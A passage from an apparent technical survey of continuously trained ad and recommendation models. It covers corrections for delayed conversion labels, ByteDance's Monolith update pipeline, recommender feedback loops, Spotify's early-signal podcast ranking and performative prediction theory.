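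Neither correction can account for clicks that haven't arrived. If only 50 of the 100 clicks have come in, the inverse formula gives 5% instead of 10%. Late clicks on older ads make up for the missing ones when traffic is steady, but not when it jumps. Suppose Twitter shows 1,000 ads an hour and every click comes an hour late. If it suddenly shows 2,000, that hour's stream has 2,000 negatives and 100 positives, and the estimated rate falls from 10% to 5%. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, using the example of a sales promotion, in which clicks surge immediately and most purchases follow later.

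### What Twitter's experiments compared

Ktena and colleagues measured performance by *relative cross entropy*. Cross entropy is a loss that grows as a model gives less probability to what happened. Relative cross entropy is the percentage by which a model's loss is lower than the loss from always predicting the average click rate, so higher is better.

In the main offline test, they trained on 668 million examples from four days and tested on 7 million from the following day, with nine hours allowed for clicks to arrive:

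| Training method | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.48 | 7.81 |
| Chapelle's method | 10.59 | 12.11 |
| Importance weights | 11.30 | 13.54 |
| Inverse formula | 12.41 | 13.58 |

The network and the period are the same, so the correction accounts for the difference between the first row and the last two. Chapelle's method is harder to compare because it trained on snapshots from the end of each day, when most of the provisional negatives had already received their clicks. On the Criteo data, with a linear model, Chapelle's method did slightly better than the inverse formula (17.32 against 17.29), and the importance weights did worse (16.30).

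The supplement reports a separate test of waiting windows, in which models were trained on two days of data and tested on the next four hours. An uncorrected model scored 8.02 with a one-hour window and 11.21 with a nine-hour window. A model with no window and the corrected loss scored 11.47. The first two models used the same loss, so the 3.19-point gain measures the harm done by the provisional negatives. The further gain of 0.26 is well outside the reported margins of error, but its cause is uncertain because both the window and the loss changed.

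Ktena and colleagues attribute that last gain to fresher data. If they're right, nine hours of staleness did very little harm, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that five minutes could be very damaging. The offline test may not have shown the harm. In live use, a model with a nine-hour window would lack the last nine hours of examples. The researchers don't say in the supplement whether the model in the test lacked them too.

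The live test lasted a week, with each method serving 1% of traffic. Importance weighting brought in 55% more revenue per thousand requests than the uncorrected loss, and clicks on paid ads rose by 23%. All the models trained continuously on fresh data, so the differences come from the correction. The test did not compare continuous training with waiting for labels. The ad system also ignored advertisers' budgets when it chose ads. In normal operation, an advertiser that has spent its budget cannot pay for more clicks, so the lasting gain could be smaller.

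Part of the gain could come from better choices between ads. Suppose one advertiser bids $1 per click on an ad with a 50% click rate, worth 50 cents per showing, and another bids $4.50 on an ad with a 10% rate, worth 45 cents. The uncorrected model values them at 33 and 41 cents, so Twitter would show the less valuable ad. But the distortion is tiny at low click rates, where a true rate of 1% appears as 0.99%. Ktena and colleagues say that users click on only a small fraction of ads, so a gain as large as 55% remains surprising.

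Offline testing did not reveal that another method would fail in live training. The method treated every ad without a click as unlabelled and, whenever a click arrived, reversed the effect of the earlier negative entry. Its offline score of 13.57 was practically equal to the best, but in live training it diverged after two days, meaning its parameters no longer settled on useful values.

### Short waits and second labels at Alibaba

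Yang and colleagues at Alibaba extended the method to purchases. They wait briefly before adding a click to the training stream. A click that converts within this window enters the stream once, as a positive. Any other click enters as a negative, then again as a positive if it converts later. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clicks convert, a true rate of 20%, and half of those conversions happen within the window. The stream then has 900 negatives and 200 positives, an apparent rate of 18.2%. Without the window, the apparent rate would be 16.7%, so waiting leaves a smaller error to correct.

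The correction relies on two auxiliary models. One estimates how likely a click is to convert late, and the other estimates how likely an apparent negative is to be real. Both need complete labels, so they train on a stream that runs, for example, 30 days behind. The main model therefore learns from clicks that are minutes old, but its corrections are based on how long conversions took a month earlier.

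On the Criteo data, the best wait was about 15 minutes, by which time roughly 35% of conversions had arrived. Shorter waits did slightly worse, and waits of more than an hour clearly hurt performance. This is better evidence for the value of fresh data than Twitter's remark about five minutes, because Yang and colleagues varied the wait directly and replayed the data in order, training on each hour and testing on the next.

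In the same replay, Twitter's importance weights did not improve AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. AUC was 0.8373 with the weights and 0.8376 for the uncorrected baseline. This result is compatible with the gains at Twitter because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Since p/(1 + p) rises whenever p does, an uncorrected model can rank clicks perfectly and still get every probability wrong, which is a problem for an advertising system that multiplies probabilities by bids. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) found that applying the inverse formula to an uncorrected model left its AUC at exactly 0.8347.

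Gu and colleagues also objected that re-entering only the late positives makes the mix of examples unrepresentative. They instead enter every click twice, first with its label after 15 minutes and later with its final label, whether positive or negative. In the example of 1,000 clicks, the stream has 300 positives among 2,000 entries. The apparent rate of 15% is further from the true 20% than when only late positives are re-entered, but every click has two entries, and importance weights correct the rate. On Criteo, this method reached an AUC of 0.8394, compared with 0.8373 for Yang and colleagues' method and 0.8429 for a model trained on perfect labels.

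In principle, a click should get a final negative label only after the attribution window closes. On Criteo data, treating a click as negative after three days worked about as well as waiting longer. In two live settings with a one-day attribution window, the method raised conversions by 8.5% compared with a model that was not continuously trained.

For teams that use batch training, Gu and colleagues built a model with several outputs, each predicting whether a conversion will come within a particular time. With a seven-day attribution window, a click made four days before the data ends trains the one-day and three-day outputs but not the five-day one. The model raised conversions by 6% over the existing batch model in a live test, so a team can correct for unfinished labels without training continuously.

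Chen and colleagues found a flaw in all the earlier importance weights. Giving a provisional negative a lower weight reduces the harm it does, but it still pushes the model in the wrong direction. They therefore estimate the probability that each apparent negative will convert and use it to split the example's loss between the positive and negative labels. On Criteo, this gave an AUC of 0.8408, compared with 0.8396 for Yang and colleagues' method. Knowing exactly which negatives were provisional would have given 0.8426, so better estimates could still help. A related version of the method raised the conversion rate by 2.28% in a live test on Alibaba's ads.

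These rankings are not very stable. Gu and colleagues report that their method beats Yang and colleagues' on Criteo, while Chen and colleagues report the reverse, and each paper finds its own method the best. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a model that trained continuously after a short wait and never received the late positives had an AUC of 0.8098, below the 0.8307 of a model that had stopped training. When only conversions within one day counted, the same procedure beat the frozen model by 0.8384 to 0.8285. Continuous training did well in Dasari's simulations, where every label arrived immediately, but with long enough delays it can be worse than stopping training.

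*Freshness or Accuracy, Why Not Both?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that can use a new click for prediction before training on it. The click immediately updates a graph linking users to products, which the model uses to make predictions. The model trains on the click only once the click has a label.

### Learning the delay from new conversions

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a newer system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which updates its advertising model hourly and predicts conversions within 30 days. It starts from a simple relation:

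rate after a short wait = true rate × share of conversions that have arrived.

If 5% of clicks convert within an hour, the true conversion rate could be 10%, with half the conversions arriving in the first hour, or 20%, with a quarter arriving in that time. The first hour's labels would be the same in both cases. The system therefore uses conversions from clicks of any age, as they arrive, to learn what share come within the first hour. It uses the hour-old clicks only to learn the true rate.

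The delays of newly arrived conversions can also be misleading. If an advertiser's traffic rises tenfold on Monday, most of Tuesday's conversions will come from Monday's clicks, so the typical delay will look short even if customers take as long to convert as before. Li and colleagues correct for this by counting the earlier clicks that could have produced each conversion, weighted by their predicted conversion rates. They assume that delays stay stable within each group of similar clicks, which they acknowledge is only approximately true in production.

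On Criteo, this closed 82% of the gap in AUC between an uncorrected model and one with perfect labels. In the same comparison, Chen and colleagues' method closed 48%, Yang and colleagues' 44% and Chapelle's 18%. Kuaishou then ran a live test on 10% of its traffic for eight days and calculated the results once all the clicks were 30 days old. Revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. These gains are far smaller than Twitter's 55%, but Kuaishou's existing model already corrected for delay and Twitter's baseline did not.

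Other recent work deals with more complicated labels. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much a customer will spend as well as whether they will buy. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) covers refunds, which can later turn a positive label negative. The original dilemma still arises outside advertising too. Gu, Tavares and colleagues (2026) describe it in a recommender for live video, where viewers click on a channel almost 90 times as often as they follow one, and some actions come hours or days after the recommendation.

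### Reading a metric before the labels mature

A team that monitors a deployed model has the same unfinished labels as the training system. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10% of clicks will convert, and 60% of conversions arrive within a day. A report on yesterday's clicks will show a conversion rate of 6%, and the model will seem to have overestimated conversions by two-thirds. The team knows the direction of this error in advance, because the conversion count can only rise. Early measurements of precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that prove correct, will be too low for the same reason.

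An early report can overstate or understate the model's overall accuracy. If a conversion hasn't arrived yet, the report counts a correct prediction of it as a mistake and an incorrect prediction of no conversion as correct. Even the reported conversion rate could be too high or too low, because refunds will remove some early positives.

When the direction is known, the team can divide the early rate by the share of conversions that usually arrive in that time. Here 6% divided by 0.6 gives the correct 10%. But the share can change. Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, note that delays differ between advertisers and can shift over time. If some advertisers start reporting sales later and only 45% of conversions arrive within a day, the early rate falls to 4.5% and the adjusted rate to 7.5%. The team may blame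 the latest update for this apparent drop of a quarter, although neither the model nor the customers have changed. Faster reporting can hide a real decline. If the true rate drops to 7.5% and the share that arrives within a day rises to 80%, the early rate is still 6%.

To tell these cases apart, the team has to follow one day's clicks over time. The first day's shortfall will shrink over the following days if conversions are just slower, but will remain if fewer customers are buying. The second and third days may give a good indication, but the team can't be certain until the full attribution window has passed.

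The labels for a version released yesterday are less complete than those for one released last month, so the newer version's conversion rate will look worse unless the team measures both versions the same length of time after each click. Even then, a version that shows more furniture ads and fewer snack ads may look worse after a day because people take longer to buy furniture.

Auditors need the history of each label as well as its final value. In Twitter's method, an ad shown at noon and clicked at three o'clock is a negative example for every model version trained in between, and a positive one afterwards. If the company overwrites the first label with the second, an auditor cannot reconstruct the data those versions were trained on.

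## ByteDance's Monolith and recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

In live tests, Twitter deployed a new version of its advertising model every ten minutes. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, updates some of its recommendation models about once a minute. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that does this. The company built it because a person's interests can shift from one minute to the next.

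A Monolith model has two kinds of parameters. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents one user, one video or one value of another feature. Training adjusts it only when that user, video or value appears in the data. The *dense network* is a neural network that turns the embeddings into a prediction, and training adjusts it on every example. A production model is usually several terabytes, and nearly all of that is embeddings.

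### From a click to a changed model

ByteDance first trains a model on stored data, in batches, and releases it. Continuous training then takes over:

1. One queue records the features behind each recommendation, and another records what users do, such as clicking on an item or liking it.
2. A program called the joiner matches each action to its features, using a key that is unique to the request. It keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk, because someone may buy an item days after seeing it.
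3. The matched features and label form a training example. Training machines read the examples as they arrive and adjust a training copy of the parameters.
4. About once a minute, the system copies to the serving machines every embedding that has changed since the last copy.
5. Once a day, when traffic is lowest, it also copies the dense network.

Users ignore most of what they see, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the negatives and corrects the predictions afterwards. Suppose users click on 1% of items and the system keeps one negative in ten. The odds of a click in the training data are then 1 to 9.9 instead of 1 to 99, and the model learns a click rate of 9.2%. Dividing its predicted odds by ten brings the rate back to 1%. Liu and colleagues do not say how long the joiner waits for a user to act before it labels an item negative, the choice that caused Twitter so much trouble.

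The two copying schedules keep the traffic manageable. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the system sends about 400 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the model. The dense network changes more slowly, and ByteDance saw no noticeable loss from serving a copy up to a day old.

### The gain from shorter intervals

Liu and colleagues tested the update interval on seven days of Criteo's advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days and cut the last two into 10, 50 or 100 equal pieces. The model predicted the clicks in one piece, trained on it, and went on to the next, which corresponds to an update interval of about five hours, one hour or 30 minutes. A batch model stayed frozen for the two days. The table gives the average AUC, which measures how well a model ranks clicked ads above unclicked ones, as a percentage:

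| Update interval | Continuous training | Frozen batch model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Cutting the update interval from five hours to one accounts for most of the gain, adding 0.12 points. Cutting it further to 30 minutes adds 0.02, which is not much more than the reported margins of 0.005 and 0.008.

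The gain from more frequent updates levels off largely because the newest information is already so recent. Every label is available immediately in this replay, so the average age of the newest information is half the update interval. That age falls from two and a half hours to 30 minutes, and then to 15. The two steps add 0.06 and 0.08 points per hour of age removed, which is about the same given the margins. At that rate, shortening the update interval from 30 minutes to one minute would add roughly another 0.02 points.

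Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but they report no test below 30 minutes. They also copied the whole model at every step of their replay, so the replay did not test the mixture ByteDance's users get, in which the embeddings are a minute old and the dense network may be a day old.

Over seven days in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, AUC was 14.0% to 18.1% higher with continuous training than with batch training. The largest gain on the Criteo data was 0.5%. The live test compared the two training modes without varying the update interval, so it doesn't show how much a team would lose by updating hourly. Liu and colleagues also don't give the age of the batch model. If it was several days old and hadn't been trained on many of the ads, a daily batch job might have achieved much of the gain.

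Later data from ByteDance support the point that these models go stale quickly. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a large production trace fell quickly between updates and recovered sharply after each one. More than 10% of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes. For a 200-terabyte model, that means sending 20 terabytes, which takes over 26 minutes on a 100-gigabit connection, so changes would accumulate faster than the system could copy them.

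Yu and colleagues propose training on the serving machines, whose processors were never more than about 20% busy. Each machine learns a correction to its embeddings from recent user behaviour and keeps it small by storing it as two thin tables whose product approximates the full change. For a table with a million rows and 64 columns, two tables of width four need about 4 million numbers instead of 64 million. In their tests, updates took less than a second, and accuracy was 0.04–0.24% higher than with systems that send selected changes over the network.

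A recommender can also respond to recent behaviour without changing its parameters, by taking that behaviour as an input. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ranks ads in a system with about 100,000 requests a second. One part compresses a user's long history into a short summary in advance. Another part reads the summary and the user's latest actions when a request arrives, so a click can affect the next ad before any further training. In a live test, clicks rose by 3.0% and the value of advertisers' conversions by 4.7%, while each request needed 15% more computing. Fresh inputs can't explain all of these gains, because the new model also learned from a larger one that read the full history.

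Precomputed summaries also go out of date. If the model reads a user's last 100 actions, and the user has taken 150 since the system last computed the summary, the oldest 50 of those are in neither the summary nor the recent actions. The gap is largest for the most active users, whose behaviour gives the model the most to learn from.

Faster updates also leave less time for testing. *WeiPS* (2020), which describes another system for continuous training, notes that teams usually evaluate a model before they deploy it, and that this delays updates. In Monolith, parameters affect users as soon as they are copied. *Trinity* (2026) instead describes testing before each release, for a recommender whose new users behave erratically. Each day the team trains a candidate and compares it with the current model. It releases the candidate only if AUC improves and the ratio of actual to predicted clicks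 gets no worse, within a small tolerance; otherwise it keeps the current model. *Trinity* explains that some days' data make the model worse, a risk that a test of average AUC over two days would not show.

### Restoring the model behind one recommendation

Suppose a user complains about a video that Monolith recommended at three in the afternoon. The user's embedding was perhaps a minute old, and the dense network was last updated the night before. If few people had watched the video, its embedding might have last changed weeks earlier. The served model therefore combined parts updated at different times, and some of them had changed again by the next minute.

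ByteDance saves a full snapshot of the training parameters once a day to recover from machine failures. The snapshots alone therefore cannot restore the exact model behind a recommendation, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss this. For a recommendation made at 3 p.m., the midnight snapshot lacks 15 hours of changes to the embeddings, and the next one includes nine hours of later changes. Both snapshots record the training copy, whose dense network is newer than the one that serves users. The system also deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set time, so the recommended video's embedding may be gone.

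A company could restore the served model by keeping a timestamped log of everything it copies to the serving machines. Auditors would start from a full copy of the serving parameters and apply the logged changes up to three o'clock. At Liu and colleagues' illustrative 400 megabytes a minute, the log would grow by 576 gigabytes a day, or about 17 terabytes a month. It would grow much faster if a tenth of the model's embeddings changed every ten minutes.

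A company could also replay the training from the midnight snapshot, using the same examples in the same order, since Monolith can already write its training examples to disk. To get exactly the same model, the company would have to record every random choice, such as which negatives the system kept, and the order in which the machines' adjustments took effect. Without those records, a replay gives a similar model, which may be enough to explain why a kind of video became popular but not why one user saw a particular video.

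For individual complaints, saving the evidence with the recommendation takes less storage: the candidates, their scores, the embeddings used to compute them and the date of the dense network. Auditors could then recompute the scores for that user. They could not work out what the same model would have recommended to somebody else, which they would need to know to check for discrimination. Under Yu and colleagues' proposal, the record would also have to identify the serving machine, because machines that learn from their own recent data can differ. For Ploshkin and colleagues' model, the record would have to include the precomputed summary.

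Daily snapshots are adequate for ByteDance's purpose, which is recovering from machine failures. Liu and colleagues assume 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, and 15 million daily users. One machine then fails about every ten days, and the system loses up to a day of learning about 15,000 users. But a rollback after bad data had corrupted the model would return every user to parameters up to a day old, or older if nobody noticed the fault at once.

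### Training on the effects of earlier recommendations

Monolith learns from users' choices among items that an earlier version recommended. Many researchers have asked whether this feedback loop gradually narrows what people see.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users. Ten new items appeared at every step, and each user chose one. Users had fixed tastes and knew on average 98% of what an item was worth to them, but they paid less attention to items further down the list. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as attractive as the top item to be chosen over it.

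The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one with full information about every user's tastes. In one condition, they collected data for 50 steps, trained each recommender once and observed it for another 50. In the other, they collected data for ten steps and then retrained on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. If two users each chose 50 items and had 25 in common, their index is 25/75, or one third. Users with similar tastes overlap somewhat even under the ideal recommender, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pairs had there.

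When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then drifted back. With retraining at every step, this excess similarity kept growing for every recommender except the random one, with no corresponding benefit to users. Users whose choices had become most like their neighbours' generally gained least from the recommendations. Two kinds of recommender made users about equally alike but differed in how unevenly they spread attention across items, so similarity between users and concentration on a few popular items should be measured separately.

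In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender in each condition. Their results did not match the original exactly, but repeated training again made users much more alike, so a programming error or chance is unlikely to explain the finding. The replication does not test the simulation's assumptions, because it shares nearly all of them.

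The comparison is hard to interpret because the recommenders differed in more than how often they trained. The one trained once could recommend only items from the first 50 steps and guided users for 50 steps, while the retrained one could also recommend newer items and guided users for 90. Some of the difference in results may come from the choice of items or the longer exposure. A fairer test would add a third recommender, retrained just as often but on choices that no recommendation had influenced. The simulated users also had fixed tastes. Real users may come to like what they see, which could strengthen the narrowing, or get bored and look elsewhere.

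Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, based their simulation on real Amazon purchases and listening on the music site Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that users took from the recommendations. On the Amazon data, higher adoption generally concentrated purchases on popular products, though the size of the effect depended on the recommender. In the most extreme case, the Gini coefficient of purchases across products rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The coefficient is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for all sales. On the Last.fm data, the changes were small.

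Each simulated user's consumption also became less diverse month by month, with every recommender. This happened at every adoption rate, even when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. The likelier explanation is how users choose for themselves. Of the items they consider, 40% come from those they have chosen most often before and another 40% from the most popular, so their habits reinforce themselves even without recommendations. At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, most clearly on Last.fm.

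These disagreements are typical of the field. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that simulations of recommenders differ so much in method, and are reported so incompletely, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. Experiments on real platforms have also had mixed results. In the research that Barlacchi and colleagues review, some recommenders led individuals to explore more but concentrated total demand on fewer products, while others narrowed what people chose or listened to.

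### When the recorded error shrinks for the wrong reason

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) shows how a feedback loop can mislead the people who monitor it. For example, if sellers ask the price a model predicts for their house and buyers pay it, the recorded sale prices match the predictions, and the next version of the model trains on them. The measured error approaches zero, even if the houses would have sold for quite different prices without the model.

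Veprikov and colleagues follow the distribution of the model's errors from one step to the next. In the simplest case, the distribution keeps its shape and only its width changes. If f₀ is the density of the errors at the start, the density at step t is

f_t(x) = ψ_t × f₀(ψ_t × x).

Errors are half their original size when ψ_t is 2 and twice their original size when it is 0.5. If ψ_t grows without limit, the errors shrink to zero, as with the house prices. If ψ_t falls to zero, the errors spread without limit, because each version learns from the last one's mistakes and adds its own. Veprikov and colleagues prove that the same two outcomes follow under somewhat looser conditions, in which a curve of this form only has to lie above the error density.

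They tested the theory on 2,000 artificial cases with two ways of updating the data. The *sliding-window* method keeps the latest 600 cases, adding one and dropping the oldest at each step. The *sampling* method picks a case at random from the full set and replaces it. In both, the new label is sometimes the true answer and sometimes the model's own prediction, with noise added to represent people who follow the model only loosely.

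The outcome depended on how many labels the model influenced and how closely people followed its predictions. The errors shrank towards zero when every new label was an exact copy of the prediction. They grew when every label came from a prediction but the noise had three times the variance of the model's error. The distribution hardly changed when only one label in ten came from a prediction.

How the data are updated affects how well a team can predict the feedback loop's later effects. With sampling, the same rule applies at every step, so in theory the width of the errors changes by a constant factor each time, and a team could measure that factor early and project it forwards. With a sliding window, the share of labels that the model has influenced rises until all the original data in the window have been replaced, which took about 600 steps in the experiment. The trend before that point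 is a poor guide to the trend afterwards. By the same reasoning, a company that trains on the latest 12 months of data might have to wait a year after releasing a model to see the loop's full strength.

The experiments used simple linear models and no recommender, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are. People can also refuse what a recommender offers, which makes it different from a price model. Still, a recommender's accuracy can rise in a similar way when it shows users only items it predicts they will like, because they will often click on them.

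None of this research measures whether shorter update intervals make a feedback loop worse. Chaney and colleagues found that users became more alike with each round of training, but in their simulation every user also made another choice each round. Moving from daily to minute-by-minute updates multiplies the number of training rounds by 1,440 without increasing the number of choices users make. A shorter interval certainly makes the recommender respond faster. A video that gets a lucky burst of clicks can rise in the ranking within minutes and collect more clicks there. With daily updates, the recommender would first average that burst with a full day of other evidence.

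One way to weaken the loop is to weight each training example to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that, with repeated training, this could make users less alike while also serving them better. They also advise companies to at least record which recommender was in use when a user made each choice, because nobody can estimate its influence later without that information.

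### Sixty days of listening as a label

A click arrives fast enough for Monolith to use within minutes, but it is weak evidence of whether the user will be glad a month later to have seen the item. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impatient Bandits* that many platforms now define success over longer periods for this reason. Spotify measures it by the number of days on which someone listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it. If a model trained on that label is updated daily, its newest fully labelled example is on average 60.5 days old.

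Spotify ranks podcasts that are new to a user by multiplying two estimates:

score = probability that the user tries the podcast × expected days of listening if they do.

A podcast that 10% of users try and then play on three days scores 0.3. One that 5% try and then play on ten days scores 0.5, so it ranks higher, although a system that optimised for clicks would rank the first one higher. The number of days is hard to estimate for a new podcast. Spotify's earlier method learned only from people who had discovered the podcast at least 60 days before, so it gave every new podcast the same default value until that data was available.

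*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the earlier paper, describes a method that uses the first days of listening as they come in. The method learns from the complete histories of older podcasts how listening on each day relates to the 60-day total. For a new podcast, it treats the early days as partial evidence of that total and updates its estimate, and the uncertainty around it, every day.

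Suppose that listeners to older podcasts came back on eight days on average, two of them in the first ten days. Podcasts vary around those averages with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and the two figures have a correlation of 0.8. Listeners to a new podcast average 2.5 days in the first ten. If that average were exact, the prediction for 60 days would be

8 + 0.8 × (3 / 0.5) × (2.5 − 2) = 10.4 days.

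If the new average came from only 16 listeners, whose individual figures have a standard deviation of 2, it would be as uncertain as the podcast's quality was to begin with. The method would then move its estimate only halfway from the old average to the new one, to 9.2. With 1,600 listeners, it would move the estimate almost all the way.

In Spotify's historical data, such predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. Zhang and colleagues then simulated recommendations for 200 podcasts, using a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error. When the algorithm relied on one proxy signal, whether a listener returned the day after discovering the podcast, it kept falling further behind the best possible choice. When it waited for full labels, it did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. The new method did almost as well as an algorithm that knew every outcome immediately.

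When the catalogue kept changing, waiting for full labels was no better than using the proxy. The catalogue held 60 podcasts and one was replaced each day, so a podcast left at about the time its first full labels arrived. The new method lost less than half as much as either alternative.

Spotify tested the method against its earlier one, which waited 60 days, in a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions were refitted on the same schedule, so the results reflect how each handled late labels rather than how often it was updated. Users tried recently released podcasts nearly 30% more often per recommendation shown, and the days and minutes of listening that followed rose by more than 50%. Across all podcasts, days of listening rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, though users tried slightly fewer podcasts. Spotify has since introduced the method for all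 users.

For comparison, the last halving of the interval in Liu and colleagues' replay raised AUC by 0.02 points. The two results can't be ranked directly because they use different measures, but a team that must wait two months for an important outcome probably has more to gain from predicting it well than from updating the model more often.

The prediction still depends on data from past podcasts. When Zhang and colleagues removed what the algorithm had learned from older podcasts, it did no better than waiting for the full labels. If listening habits changed so that a strong first week no longer meant a loyal audience, the early predictions would be wrong, and Spotify would need up to 60 days to find out for certain. Days of listening are also a proxy for satisfaction. Over 60 days, a daily news podcast can collect 60 of them, but a weekly podcast can collect only about nine unless listeners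 return to old episodes, even if people value the weekly one more.

The live system also lacked a safeguard that the simulated one had. In the simulations, the algorithm sometimes recommended a podcast because its estimate for that podcast was uncertain, which produced data to improve the estimate. The live version always ranked podcasts by its current best estimate. A podcast whose first few listeners happened to lose interest could therefore drop down the list and gather little new evidence, unless people found it another way, such as by searching. Spotify's model also learns from those discoveries.

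## Spam and card fraud: people who adapt to the model

Unlike most listeners whose behavior feeds Spotify's podcast model, spammers and card thieves have a reason to mislead the models that screen them. When a spam filter starts blocking one kind of message, spammers write another, so each new version of the filter changes the messages that later versions have to classify. How often the operator should update such a model depends on how quickly these people adapt and how soon the operator finds out what they did.

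### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank considers a borrower risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. This looks like ordinary drift in the bank's data, and the usual response is to retrain the model.

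Repeated retraining can settle down. Suppose the bank bases its interest rates on the model, and the default rate in one group of borrowers is

8% + 0.6 × predicted default rate.

The first version, trained on loans made before the bank charged for risk, predicts that 8% of the group will default. The bank sets its rates accordingly, and 12.8% default. The second version predicts 12.8%, and 15.7% default. Each version's prediction is closer to 20%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

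They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here the sensitivity ε is how far the data's distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much a change in the data or parameters can alter the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and the factor is 0.6, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7.2 and then to 4.3. With a factor of 1.2, the predicted default rate would rise at every retraining until it could go no higher.

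If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. One of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples works like an app that predicts whether a road will be congested. If the app gives a probability of 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear; otherwise they take it and it fills up. The model predicts no congestion when retrained after a clear day and congestion when retrained after a congested one, so its predictions alternate forever, and updating more often only makes them alternate faster.

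*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that many real decisions have a threshold of this kind, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a set level. A spam filter that blocks every message above a certain score also has one.

A model can still settle when the condition is broken. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. They retrained the bank's model cautiously, taking one small step per round. The model settled when applicants could change these features only a little, even though the proof for this method covers none of the settings tested. It never settled when applicants could change them a great deal.

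An operator can always reach a weaker kind of stability by keeping several versions of the model and picking one at random for each case. This mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the successive versions produced by any low-regret online algorithm form such a mixture, however people respond.

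The drawback is that reaching stability can take many releases. Ignoring constant factors, an algorithm whose regret per round falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of releases, needs about 10,000 releases to come within 0.01 of stability. Farina and Perdomo give a method that needs only a few dozen for a model with ten parameters, but that number grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need millions of releases.

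A stable model isn't necessarily good. The bank's stable model correctly predicts a default rate of 20%, so neither an accuracy report nor another retraining would reveal a fault. But 12 of those 20 percentage points come from the interest rates that the bank set using the model's predictions.

A stable model also doesn't always have the lowest possible error, though Perdomo and colleagues prove that it comes close when the model influences the data only weakly. In another of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. Say the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.188. A prediction of 83% is wrong, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, yet its error is lower, at 0.183. The exaggerated prediction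 makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. If heads stood for a risky borrower defaulting, the model with the lowest error would make default more likely than the stable model would.

### Greedy and lazy deployment

In that theory, the operator sees all the data a model produces before retraining. In practice, cases arrive one at a time, and after each one the operator must decide whether to release the adjusted model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two policies that both adjust the model after every example and differ only in how often they update the deployed version. *Greedy deployment* releases each adjustment immediately, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a "fully online" feedback loop. *Lazy deployment* releases the model only after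 many examples.

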